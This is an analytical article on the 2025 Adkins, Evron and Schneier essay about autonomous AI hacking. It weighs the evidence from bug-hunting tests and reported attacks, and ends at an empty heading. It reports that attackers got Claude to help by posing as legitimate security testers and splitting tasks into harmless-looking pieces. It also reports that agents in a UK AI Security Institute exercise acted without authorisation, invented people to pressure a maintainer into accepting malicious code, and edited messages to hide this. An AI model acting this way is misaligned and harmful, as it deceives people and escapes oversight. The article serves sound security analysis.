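# Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier on autonomous AI hacking

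## The essay, its authors and the warning that came before it

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier, is a short essay about computer attacks that AI systems carry out largely on their own. CSO, a trade publication for corporate security managers, published it on 8 October 2025. The authors argued that AI can now do key parts of breaking into computers, that this may shift an already uneven contest completely in attackers' favour, and that defenders could respond with their own AI in four phases. Six weeks earlier, Adkins and Evron (2025) had posted a blunter warning with a time limit on LinkedIn, titled *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming*.

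### The basic terms

Suppose a company sells appointment-booking software to a few thousand medical clinics, and patients can use it to upload a photograph of their insurance card. The programmers forgot to make the software check that the file is a photograph, so a stranger can send a small program instead, and the clinic's computer will run it. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not. That program is an *exploit*, which is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability.

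When the company learns of its mistake, it writes a *patch*, a change to the software that adds the missing check. The patch protects a clinic only once the clinic installs it, so a clinic that waits a month stays open to attack for that month. The sequence is the same for large products. Google lists five steps for its Chrome browser: someone finds the bug, staff judge how serious it is, engineers fix it, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser so that the update takes effect.

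The flaw is a *zero-day* until the booking company has a patch ready, even if the company already knows about it. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because no customer can install a fix. In 2025, Google said that its vulnerability-hunting AI, Big Sleep, had found one in SQLite, a popular open-source database engine (The Record, *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). Google said that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they were preparing to use it. It is now listed as CVE-2025-6965 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs.

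Getting into the clinic's computer is one stage of a longer attack. The attacker first has to find clinics that run the software, and after the break-in has to keep access, avoid notice, locate the patient records and copy them out. Security people call the whole sequence the *attack chain*. An *AI agent* is a language model that runs tools and takes a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent told to get the records would try something, read the result and choose its next move. The same kind of agent could also read the booking company's code before release and spot the missing check, and the second half of the essay depends on that possibility.

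### Who the authors are

In 2025 Adkins was Google's vice-president for security engineering. One of the essay's examples of what AI can already do is Google's Big Sleep, whose first results Adkins had announced that August, as TechRadar reported in *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. She gave the number of vulnerabilities as 20, but both the LinkedIn post and the essay put it at "dozens". Google also has a stake in the remedy. Its *How we're securing the AI frontier* introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that automatically improves code security, which is close to what the essay hopes defenders will get.

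Evron was chief executive of Knostic, a company he founded in 2023 with Sounil Yu, formerly chief security scientist at Bank of America. Knostic sells controls that stop a company's AI assistant from giving employees information they shouldn't see, such as colleagues' salaries. In *Ending LLM Oversharing*, which announced that the firm had raised a total of $14.3 million, Evron wrote that "AI will need Knostic". The product doesn't find or patch vulnerabilities, so he was not advertising it in the essay, though a seller of AI security does benefit when executives worry about AI. He was also "CISO-in-Residence" (chief information security officer) at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that later did much to spread the essay's ideas.

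Schneier is the best known of the three outside the security industry, with more than a dozen books and a newsletter and blog that reach over 250,000 readers. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a fellow, he also teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, sits on the board of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and heads security architecture at the company Inrupt. He has no evident product to promote through the essay. He brought to it a way of thinking about automation that he and Nathan Sanders had set out in June 2025. They argued that AI displaces people when it beats them on speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and the essay uses those four criteria as a test for hacking.

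Google's interest is the most relevant of these to the evidence, because the company was reporting on its own system and one of the authors had made the announcement. The essay's case does not depend on that example, since most of the others come from outside Google.

### The August post

Adkins posted her version of the warning on LinkedIn on 27 August 2025. LinkedIn encodes the time of posting in a number in the post's address, which appears in a copy a reader saved two days later. Later accounts disagree about the date, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a paper that Evron led, puts it slightly too late, in September 2025. September may be when more people heard of the warning.

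The post states the forecast twice, more strongly the first time. Adkins and Evron first said that the industry was "six months away, but hopefully longer" from a cataclysm of vulnerabilities. A few lines later they wrote, "Within six months, AI could make exploitation so fast it breaks cyber defense". Only the date is uncertain in the first version, but the "could" in the second makes the event itself uncertain too. Adkins made the timeframe a little less clear by introducing the post as thoughts on the next 12 months. Read literally, the six-month limit ran out at the end of February 2026.

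The two did not say what would count as broken defence. For the clinics, it most likely means that working exploits would appear so soon after a flaw became known that no customer could install the patch in time. But they did not specify how soon that is or how many organisations would have to suffer, so the forecast is hard to score even though it has a deadline.

Adkins and Evron based their warning on recent events. AI had reached the top of a leaderboard for people who report bugs for money, teams in a US government contest had built bug-finding systems and released them for anyone to use, and Big Sleep had found its first bugs. They also put some of the blame on the defenders' side, where programmers were using AI assistants to write far more code, often by "vibe coding" (describing what one wants and letting the AI write it). Adkins and Evron thought this removed critical checks and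 produced insecure software in bulk. Among attackers, they pointed to APT28, a hacking group that was using language models to operate with tools already present on its victims' machines.

From this they concluded that attackers "are already in their AI singularity moment", while the defenders' moment had not begun. "Singularity" is borrowed from speculation about AI, where it means a point past which change is too fast for anyone to follow or predict. The post doesn't define the word, which conveys alarm more than it describes anything someone could check.

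But in the same post, Adkins and Evron conceded that fuzzing and static analysis "still surpass many agents". Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes, while static analysis examines code for known kinds of mistake without running it. If these techniques, both older than language models, still beat many agents at finding flaws in the summer of 2025, then part of the danger lay in what agents might become, and six months was a guess about how fast they would improve. Adkins and Evron said that theirs was "not a message of doom", and most of the rest of the post is largely familiar advice, such as retiring old systems and finding one's own flaws first.

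### The October essay

With Schneier as third author, the argument became longer and more orderly. The essay opens by stating that AI agents are now hacking computers, then lists events from June to September 2025. Bug hunts and contests come first, followed by criminals and a piece of Russian malware that used language models in real attacks.

The second part concerns a tipping point. Adkins and colleagues argued that defenders could no longer assume they would have time to patch once a vulnerability became known, or that keeping its details quiet would prevent attackers from using it. They also expected attackers to become more flexible. Today a gang that wants to use an unknown flaw usually has to find it months ahead, but an agent might look for one during a break-in, when it meets unfamiliar software. Applying Schneier's four dimensions, they reasoned that an agent can be useful without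 outdoing a skilled human at everything, as long as it is much faster or can work on thousands of targets at once. The main effect they foresaw was that ordinary criminals would acquire abilities that had been rare and expensive.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier expected defence to develop in four overlapping phases. In the first, AI makes vulnerability research easier for far more people. In the second, organisations make that research a permanent function, which the three writers named VulnOps, for vulnerability operations. In the third, the research moves into software development, so that AI finds and repairs flaws before release (continuous discovery/continuous repair, or CD/CR). The fourth is the self-healing network, whose owner patches running software without waiting for the vendor. A clinic, for example, would repair its booking software itself. They recognised that this raises awkward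 questions about who is responsible for a repair that goes wrong.

They wrote at the end, "These are all speculations," and added that attack and defence might both develop differently from what they imagined. The disclaimer fits the phases, which are full of "could" and "might". It fits the earlier pages less well, because those state as fact that agents have taken part in real attacks and that time to patch can no longer be taken for granted. Both statements can already be right or wrong. In places they also blurred what is already happening with what may happen. They wrote that agents can "completely automate a criminal's command", but a little later they wrote that key parts of the attack chain are becoming automated and that the most skilled humans will probably keep an edge for now, and these weaker statements are the safer reading of their claim.

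The October essay is calmer in tone than the August post, and it drops the six-month date without giving another. The authors still write about a singularity, but it is now one they are "potentially" looking at rather than one attackers have "already" reached. They also dropped the complaint about vibe coding, which had been one of the reasons for expecting more vulnerabilities. The essay is bolder on one point. It replaces the concession about fuzzing with the assertion that agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". Both statements can be true, since the first compares agents with other software and the second compares them with people, but they leave very different impressions of how good the agents of 2025 were.

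### How people responded

Schneier reposted the essay, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, on his blog, Schneier on Security, on 10 October, and the first objection appeared in the comments within hours. Clive Robinson objected to the word "sophistication", which he thought should not suggest reasoning. He argued that the systems were doing known things faster and on a larger scale, and that defenders could use the same ability to recognise faults. Few other direct replies were published.

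The fullest response was to the August post, in a segment of IBM's weekly podcast *Security Intelligence* about a week after the episode that IBM lists for 17 September. Troy Bettencourt, the head of IBM's X-Force security group, called six months "wildly unreasonable" and thought a couple of years more likely, according to the transcript in Learning Library's *AI Threats*. He based this on his group's trials of many commercial AI attack tools for its own work, which includes staging break-ins to test clients. The group had found the tools good at scanning for flaws and choosing among them but poor at linking several exploits together. His colleague Cris Thomas added that people who forecast better attackers tend to forget that defenders will have the same years to improve. IBM too sells security services, so neither man was disinterested.

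Most of the response came later and indirectly, through work that adopted the authors' terms or disputed their outlook. Much of the favorable response came from people close to them. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here*, wrote that Evron's LinkedIn post was among the first things to change his mind. Mogull is chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, where Evron held his residency. The Cloud Security Alliance paper of May 2026 credits the October essay with introducing VulnOps and urges security chiefs to build a VulnOps function. Evron and Adkins signed a 2026 call to action, and in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* Evron repeats the August line about the attackers' singularity almost word for word. The spread of the vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that outsiders had examined the argument and found it sound.

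Schneier's later writing is less settled. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, he judged that AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities had "increased dramatically over the past few months", but he also listed what he did not know, and the Berkman Klein Center described the piece as optimistic. The security company CrowdStrike also avoided describing the threat as a catastrophe. Its *Tune In* includes a warning that a tenfold rise in discovery would turn the 48,000 new CVEs of 2025 into nearly half a million, but the next heading describes this as not an "End of the World" situation.

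Security Boulevard's *Breaking the Patch Sound Barrier Part 2* (2026) defines the "vulnerability apocalypse" as a rapid step increase in the number of vulnerabilities, the speed of exploit development, the volume of exploitation and the incidents that result. People can measure these things, at least roughly, and the four need not rise together. For example, the number of newly found vulnerabilities could jump without a matching rise in incidents, which would meet the first part of the definition but not the last.

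## What tests and reported attacks show about AI hacking

Adkins and colleagues backed their claim that AI agents are now hacking computers with nine examples from the summer of 2025. Four were tests or bug hunts by companies and researchers, and the other five were attacks or tools that attackers might use. All nine have some basis in fact, but the essay tends to leave out what people contributed, and several of its figures are overstated.

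### Bug hunts and contests

HackerOne runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their websites and software, often for money. It ranks these outsiders by reputation, and they earn more reputation for reporting more important flaws, according to The Donut's *The top hacker in America is an AI bot* (2025). In June 2025 an AI system from the startup XBOW took first place in the US ranking.

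XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, according to its post *The Road to Top 1*, but the essay counts them as over 1,000 new vulnerabilities. By the time of the post, software owners had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid, mostly without fixing them, so about 41% of the reports had succeeded. Another 158 were awaiting a decision. Of the rest, 208 described flaws that someone had already reported, and 209 were marked "informative", often because a programme's rules excluded that kind of flaw. XBOW also wrote in the post that owners had confirmed every submission as real, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

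XBOW's system, which the company calls fully autonomous, found the flaws without help. But staff built the scoring method that picked promising targets, sorted some of the programmes' rules by hand, and reviewed every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The company also ran separate checks on what the AI found, such as opening a web page in a browser to see whether the injected code ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, telling an audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

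XBOW's first place is good evidence that it can find vulnerabilities at scale. Many of them were serious, since owners rated 54 critical and 242 high. But the ranking adds up reports, which favors XBOW because it could scan thousands of web applications at once and no person below it could. First place therefore doesn't show that XBOW was the most skilled hacker in the country, and the essay's line about rivalling elite humans "in sophistication" needs other support.

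The essay is least accurate about the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Adkins and colleagues wrote that the seven finalists found "54 new vulnerabilities in a target system, in four hours (of compute)". But the organisers had planted those flaws for the contest. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

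*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 scored tasks from 24 open-source projects in the final, rather than a single target system. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, lists time limits of 6 and 12 hours. The essay's figure of four hours matches neither those limits nor the total.

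The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and these are better evidence for the essay's argument than the number it used. DARPA reported 18 of them, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects and found that the systems had patched 12 of the flaws.

In August, Adkins and Evron had conceded that fuzzing still beat many AI agents. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by running ordinary fuzzing alone on the same planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contest systems, most of which combined fuzzing with language models, found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Triggering many of these required an input that had a complicated format or met several conditions at once, and a language model could work out such an input by reading the code. In 15 of the 22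 cases, the system also knew which lines had recently changed, which greatly narrowed the search.

The contest tested defensive skills. To prove a flaw existed, a system only had to supply an input that made the program misbehave, such as by crashing. Turning such an input into a working exploit can take much more work. The systems were less reliable at repairing flaws than at finding them, and even the top two teams got about one patch in five or six wrong.

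In August, Adkins announced 20 flaws found by Google's Big Sleep and called them the system's "first", in a post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google's AI Agent 'Big Sleep' Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. The "dozens" that the essay credits to Big Sleep may therefore include later finds. According to a company statement reprinted by Slashdot, the AI found and reproduced each of the 20 without human help, and an expert checked each one before Google told the software's maintainers. Google withheld the details until the maintainers had patches, so outsiders could not yet judge how serious the flaws were. People had a larger part in Big Sleep's best-known find, the SQLite flaw. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the company's threat-intelligence staff had picked up signs of a coming attack, and Big Sleep worked from what they knew.

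The reproduction study, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), dealt with flaws that were already public. It describes CVE-GENIE, a group of cooperating AI agents that take an entry from the CVE catalogue and try to produce an exploit and a script that verifies it. The largest experiment covered 841 CVEs, and Adkins and colleagues put the number reproduced in the hundreds. The study didn't test whether the agents could find new vulnerabilities, but it bears directly on the essay's warning about time to patch, because a clinic that hasn't yet updated its booking software depends on attackers needing a while to turn a public description into an exploit. The researchers released their code and the records of every run, so anyone can check the work, which is true of few of the essay's other examples.

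### Newer tests

A web browser is much harder to attack than most of the software in these tests, because its makers build in defences against hostile web pages. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working exploits for Firefox in a test where the previous model had produced 2. The August post's forecast of what AI would be able to do by the end of February was therefore only slightly early. But Adkins and Evron had predicted that defences would break, and a laboratory test can't show whether that happened.

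Mozilla, which makes Firefox, counted 271 flaws that the model had found in the browser, of which 3 warranted CVEs. Browser makers fix many mistakes that no attacker could use alone, so the total mainly measures how thoroughly the model searched, rather than how many separate ways a criminal could get into a computer.

In June 2026 the Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, judged that Mythos could find, verify and exploit even unknown vulnerabilities far more effectively than older models. It warned in the subtitle of its assessment, *Nové AI frontier modely významně navyšují schopnost autonomně detekovat a zneužívat zranitelnosti* (2026), that misuse was a matter of time.

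More recently, attackers stole a company's source code, and Google Cloud's security consultants needed to find the flaws in it before the attackers did. Working with several AI agents and human reviewers, the consultants confirmed more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days, according to Tarre (2026) in *Google Cloud unveils AI harness that finds flaws fast*. The result comes from real client work, but Google chose which engagement to publicise, and it sells the service.

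### The attacks of summer 2025

In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned that someone posing as a ministry official was emailing a malicious program to government offices. The program, LAMEHUG, sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen, a language model from China that anyone can use online, and ran the commands Qwen returned. These commands listed the computer's hardware and software and copied documents for the attackers to collect.

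CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) shows that the attackers had written the descriptions in advance. The model turned these fixed descriptions into commands but didn't decide what to look for or what to do next, so LAMEHUG isn't an AI agent. People also took over the email account that sent the messages and the servers that received the stolen files. The essay is right that the model generated commands for scouting and theft in real time, but wrong to describe this as automating "the cyberattack process".

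LAMEHUG is still the best documented of the five cases. CERT-UA published technical data that other analysts could examine, and it has no product to sell, although as a Ukrainian agency it isn't neutral about Russia. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists it as the first known malware of its kind. CERT-UA had only moderate confidence that the Russian group APT28 was responsible. Securitricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) summarises an analysis that said the attack appeared to be a proof of concept, which would fit how little the model added.

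The essay's strongest example is an extortion campaign in which a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside victims' networks and disguised malware so that security products would miss it. It then read the stolen financial records, proposed ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 and wrote a threatening note for each victim.

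Adkins and colleagues wrote that the criminal had used Claude "to automate the entire cyberattack process". Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, had encouraged that reading by saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark that OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* repeats. But Anthropic's own report describes a person who gave Claude a file of preferred methods, a cover story about authorised security testing and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic described Claude's role in the break-ins as "direct operational support". The company was more explicit in November, when it wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the extortionist had started with access through compromised remote-access systems and that humans "remained very much in the loop".

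The word "entire" is therefore inaccurate, because a person directed Claude throughout. Claude's involvement in every stage, from scouting to the ransom note, was still new and alarming. Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims, and its staff wrote the ransom notes and summaries in its report as simulations. The company didn't say whether anyone paid.

In the same report, Anthropic described a seller in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written or repaired the difficult parts without help. The essay's phrase "advanced evasion capabilities" comes from Anthropic's shorter summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Anthropic reproduced some of the seller's advertisements, so the offer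 can be partly checked, but it did not identify any victims. The AI did not hack anything in this case, so the case supports a different part of the essay, the prediction that ordinary criminals would acquire abilities that had been rare.

HexStrike-AI is a free tool that lets AI agents run more than 150 security programs. Its maker intended it for people who test their clients' defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*. In September 2025, the security company Check Point warned that criminals had begun trying it on newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that many companies use to manage network traffic. The evidence was talk on criminal forums, where people who boast may be lying or selling something. Check Point's *Hexstrike-AI* reports that attackers "claim" to have cut the work of exploitation from days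 to under ten minutes, and iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors". Check Point, which sells security products, showed that criminals were interested in the tool, but not that they had used it to break into any network.

There is even less evidence about Villager, a testing tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses the DeepSeek language model. Adkins and colleagues wrote that it "completely" automates attack chains, but they mentioned no attack that used it and no test of how well it works. At most, Villager shows that such tools were available.

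### The espionage campaign and what followed

In mid-September 2025, three weeks before the essay appeared, Anthropic detected an operation that fits the authors' description much better than any case available to them. It disclosed the operation in November. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

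Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The percentage is striking as a measure of labour saved, but it is otherwise hard to interpret because the few minutes of human work included the most important decisions.

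Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Again the company named no victims, and it published no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks.

By September 2026 Anthropic had more cases and was publishing more of the evidence. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical traces for several of them. One Russian espionage group had set up AI agents that monitored whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Microsoft had already described one of that group's methods in July, so at least part of the account has a second source. Suspected members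 of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

Some of these cases come close to the essay's forecast that attackers would look for unknown flaws during a break-in rather than months ahead. A French-speaking activist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, in a single session, and it worked on at least four sites. A group in China that included two undergraduates had agents searching for flaws around the clock. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in one major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A separate search of network appliances found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

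A year after the essay, the most autonomous operations Anthropic has described are still not fully automated, but the human role has shrunk to choosing targets, giving approvals, and collecting and reviewing what the AI has stolen. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these attackers were using weaker AI than the best available.

### When the test subjects attacked

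Adkins, Evron and Schneier imagined agents that carry out a criminal's or a government's wishes. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported agents that attacked real people when nobody had asked them to. The institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by an OpenAI model with its safeguards against hacking switched off.

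In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Schneier read the institute's published instructions to the agents and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. His conclusion is charitable, given that the agent invented people to deceive a stranger, but it suggests that better-written rules might have prevented some of this behavior.

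The institute knows that this happened in about 8% of runs because it counted them all. That figure comes from one exercise with a particular set of models and rules, and it could be very different under other conditions. XBOW's ranking and the Firefox exploits have the same limitation, since the testers decided what the AI would face and what counted as success. No comparable rate exists for real attacks. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and it wrote that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it has found. It also has a commercial interest in how readers interpret these cases, because it sells the model that the attackers used and recommends AI to defenders. Its reports are good evidence that such attacks have happened, but they can't show how common they are.

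## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use AI agents to find vulnerabilities, so proof that the agents work doesn't show which side gains more. Adkins and colleagues thought attackers would gain more. They start from the claim that defenders can no longer rely on having time to patch flaws or on keeping them secret.

There is good evidence for part of this claim. Secrecy offered weak protection even before language models, because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. *The Collapse*, a page on Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, describes a tool that Thomas Dullien built in 2004. It compared a program before and after a fix, and an expert could use the comparison to find the flaw. AI can now do much of the expert's work. The Firefox browser's code is public, so outsiders can read a security fix before users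 receive it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that the AI model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who did this could have an exploit ready before any user could install the patch.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier next argue that speed, scale or scope alone can make an agent useful. This applies equally to a defender's agent, which could check more code than any human team without being cleverer than its members, so by itself the argument favours neither side.

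Adkins, Evron and Schneier argued that AI would turn rare expertise into a commodity. How soon that happens depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring or refusing requests. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an AI company that restricts a dangerous new model delays the spread of its abilities by about half a year.

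Many small organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers had no reason to target them, and attacks that take little effort would remove that protection. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, since defences that stop one of them will stop them all. That is true of a well-defended bank, but not of these small organisations.

The last step is the most speculative. Adkins, Evron and Schneier write that the balance "has long skewed towards the attackers" and that AI threatens "to tip the scales completely". The usual reason for the first claim is that an attacker needs only one of the many ways in that a defender must guard. The second claim is an extrapolation. Most of the essay's examples concern what AI can do for someone looking for flaws or breaking in, and none compares that with what the same AI could do for defenders.

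Adkins and colleagues warned of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers" but didn't define the term. They came closest when they wrote that attack capabilities could accelerate beyond "our individual and collective capability to handle". This could mean that defence stops working permanently, or that attackers adopt AI sooner and defenders have some very bad years before they catch up. The second reading fits the essay better, because its four phases of defence would be pointless if attackers had won permanently.

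### What a faster exploit costs

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much the lost time matters. In it, the booking company announces a flaw and releases a patch on the same day. A clinic is exposed from the day attackers have an exploit until the day it installs the patch, so its exposure is the time to patch minus the time to exploit. If the clinic installs the patch before attackers have an exploit, its exposure is zero.

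| Time the clinic takes to patch | Exposure if an exploit takes 5 days | Exposure if an exploit takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 days | 29.5 days |
| 5 days | 0 days | 4.5 days |
| 3 days | 0 days | 2.5 days |

The slow clinic was already exposed for 25 days, so an exploit that arrives ten times sooner adds only 4.5 days, or 18%. If it patched in 3 days, it would cut its exposure from 29.5 days to 2.5, even against the faster attackers. The clinic that patches in 5 days used to be safe and now isn't, so in one sense it loses more. Faster exploitation therefore most affects organisations that were already careful.

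Attackers can also gain only so much from speed. Once an exploit takes half a day to write, writing it instantly saves them only another half day. After that, they gain mainly by using flaws before anyone announces them, or by having more flaws to use, since a clinic with twice as many flaws to patch has twice as many chances to patch one too late.

Some organisations do aim to patch in three days. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that a directive from the US cyber security agency CISA recommends patching the most dangerous flaws that quickly.

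### Objections to the argument

Schneier himself has given one of the best reasons to doubt that AI favours attackers. In April 2026 he wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that defenders who find an exploitable flaw can patch it and "deny it to attackers forever". An attacker's discovery is useful only until someone else finds the same flaw. If AI can find nearly every findable flaw in a program, a company that uses it to search before release gains a lasting advantage.

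Using AI to find vulnerabilities helps defenders only when somebody maintains the software. Schneier pointed to internet-connected cars, refrigerators and security cameras, and to the industrial equipment in power grids and refineries. Much of the older software in these systems has no security team to update it, and some of it can't be patched at all, so finding its vulnerabilities more easily mostly helps attackers.

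Clive Robinson's objection that AI only automates known attacks, without reasoning, is less damaging. Most of the essay's argument holds even if he was right, because an automated known attack still works on a clinic that hasn't patched its software. Later developments have also weakened his view of the technology. By March 2026 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, was describing a flaw that AI had found in the core of the Linux operating system, and he said he wasn't sure how a human could have found it.

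Another argument that AI favors attackers is that they get faster feedback. An attacker learns at once whether an exploit worked, while a defender may wait months to find out whether an alert was real or a system was secure. AI improves fastest where it can easily check its own results, so it should improve faster at attack. Zero Day Clock credits this argument to Adkins, Evron and Schneier, but it isn't in their essay. The same page also attributes it to Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, under the name "Verifier's Law".

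The argument is convincing for some defensive work, such as spotting an intruder or checking that a patch breaks nothing. It is weaker for finding flaws, because an input that crashes a program gives feedback as clear to a programmer who wants to fix it as to an attacker. The contest systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge relied on this feedback.

Outside experts have disagreed in both directions. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto 2026), Stamos, Kevin Mandia and Morgan Adamski predicted two to three years of upheaval. Mandia called it "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Stamos said that AI was finding flaws exponentially faster but might need another six months or a year to make the same leap in turning them into exploits that defeat modern protections. Anthropic reported its Firefox exploits within weeks. But Mandia had founded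 a company that builds AI agents for breaking into networks, and Stamos worked for a security company, so both could benefit commercially from customers' worries.

Six months later, Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) collected the views of people who thought established controls could largely contain the danger. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommended monitoring agents and limiting their permissions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He objected that it didn't explain how the attack would work or escape law enforcement.

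These experts were mostly answering fears of AI escaping human control, which Adkins and colleagues didn't write about. A company can limit the permissions of its own agents, but not those of a criminal's agents. Martin's objection does apply to the August 2025 post, which was just as vague about how defences would fail.

### How Schneier's view has changed

Schneier once expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. In 2018 he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier on Security) that computers were good at speed, scale and scope, while people were good at thinking and adapting. He argued that defence was in the worse position because it depended on people, who are slow and get bored, so it stood to gain more as AI took over their work. He called AI the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defence "up to par with offense".

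In the 2025 essay, Adkins, Evron and Schneier use the same three qualities and add sophistication, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Neither the essay nor Adkins and Evron's earlier post explains what was wrong with the 2018 reasoning. The two conclusions can be reconciled if attackers adopt AI first and defenders benefit later, though Schneier didn't say so in the essay.

His April 2026 piece comes close to that position. He expected new software to favour defenders, because AI could find and fix its flaws during development, and he expected attackers to concentrate on old software. He also listed five unknowns:

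- how well AI can find flaws in commercial software without seeing its source code
- how much better AI will get at writing secure code
- how quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers can install them
- how plentiful and how hard to find the remaining flaws are, and how well attackers coordinate
- whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders come to rely on

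He was less confident about the third, the one in the clinic example, than about discovery, because a good patch requires more testing and a broader understanding of the software. He was also wary of the companies' announcements, and called Anthropic's launch of Mythos a "PR play".

By July Schneier was writing less about the balance between attackers and defenders and more about who can attack. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he argued that AI lets people do harm without the skill it used to require. They therefore skip the years of training in which people usually absorb a professional code. He wrote that small open models, especially in groups, were "just as good as the frontier models", which is hard to reconcile with the gap that Barry measured three months later. But a gap of half a year doesn't much affect his conclusion, since he thought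 that controls by the big AI companies would delay the problem by only a few months. He agreed with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, that the standard security advice still held and had become more urgent.

In August, Schneier moved further from the original question in his keynote at the DEF CON hacking conference, published as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026). He distinguished people who use AI to hack from AIs that hack on their own, without malice, because they find an unintended way to meet a goal. He considered the second kind of hacking potentially more destabilising, and extended the idea from software to tax codes and financial rules.

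### The six-month forecast and the field data

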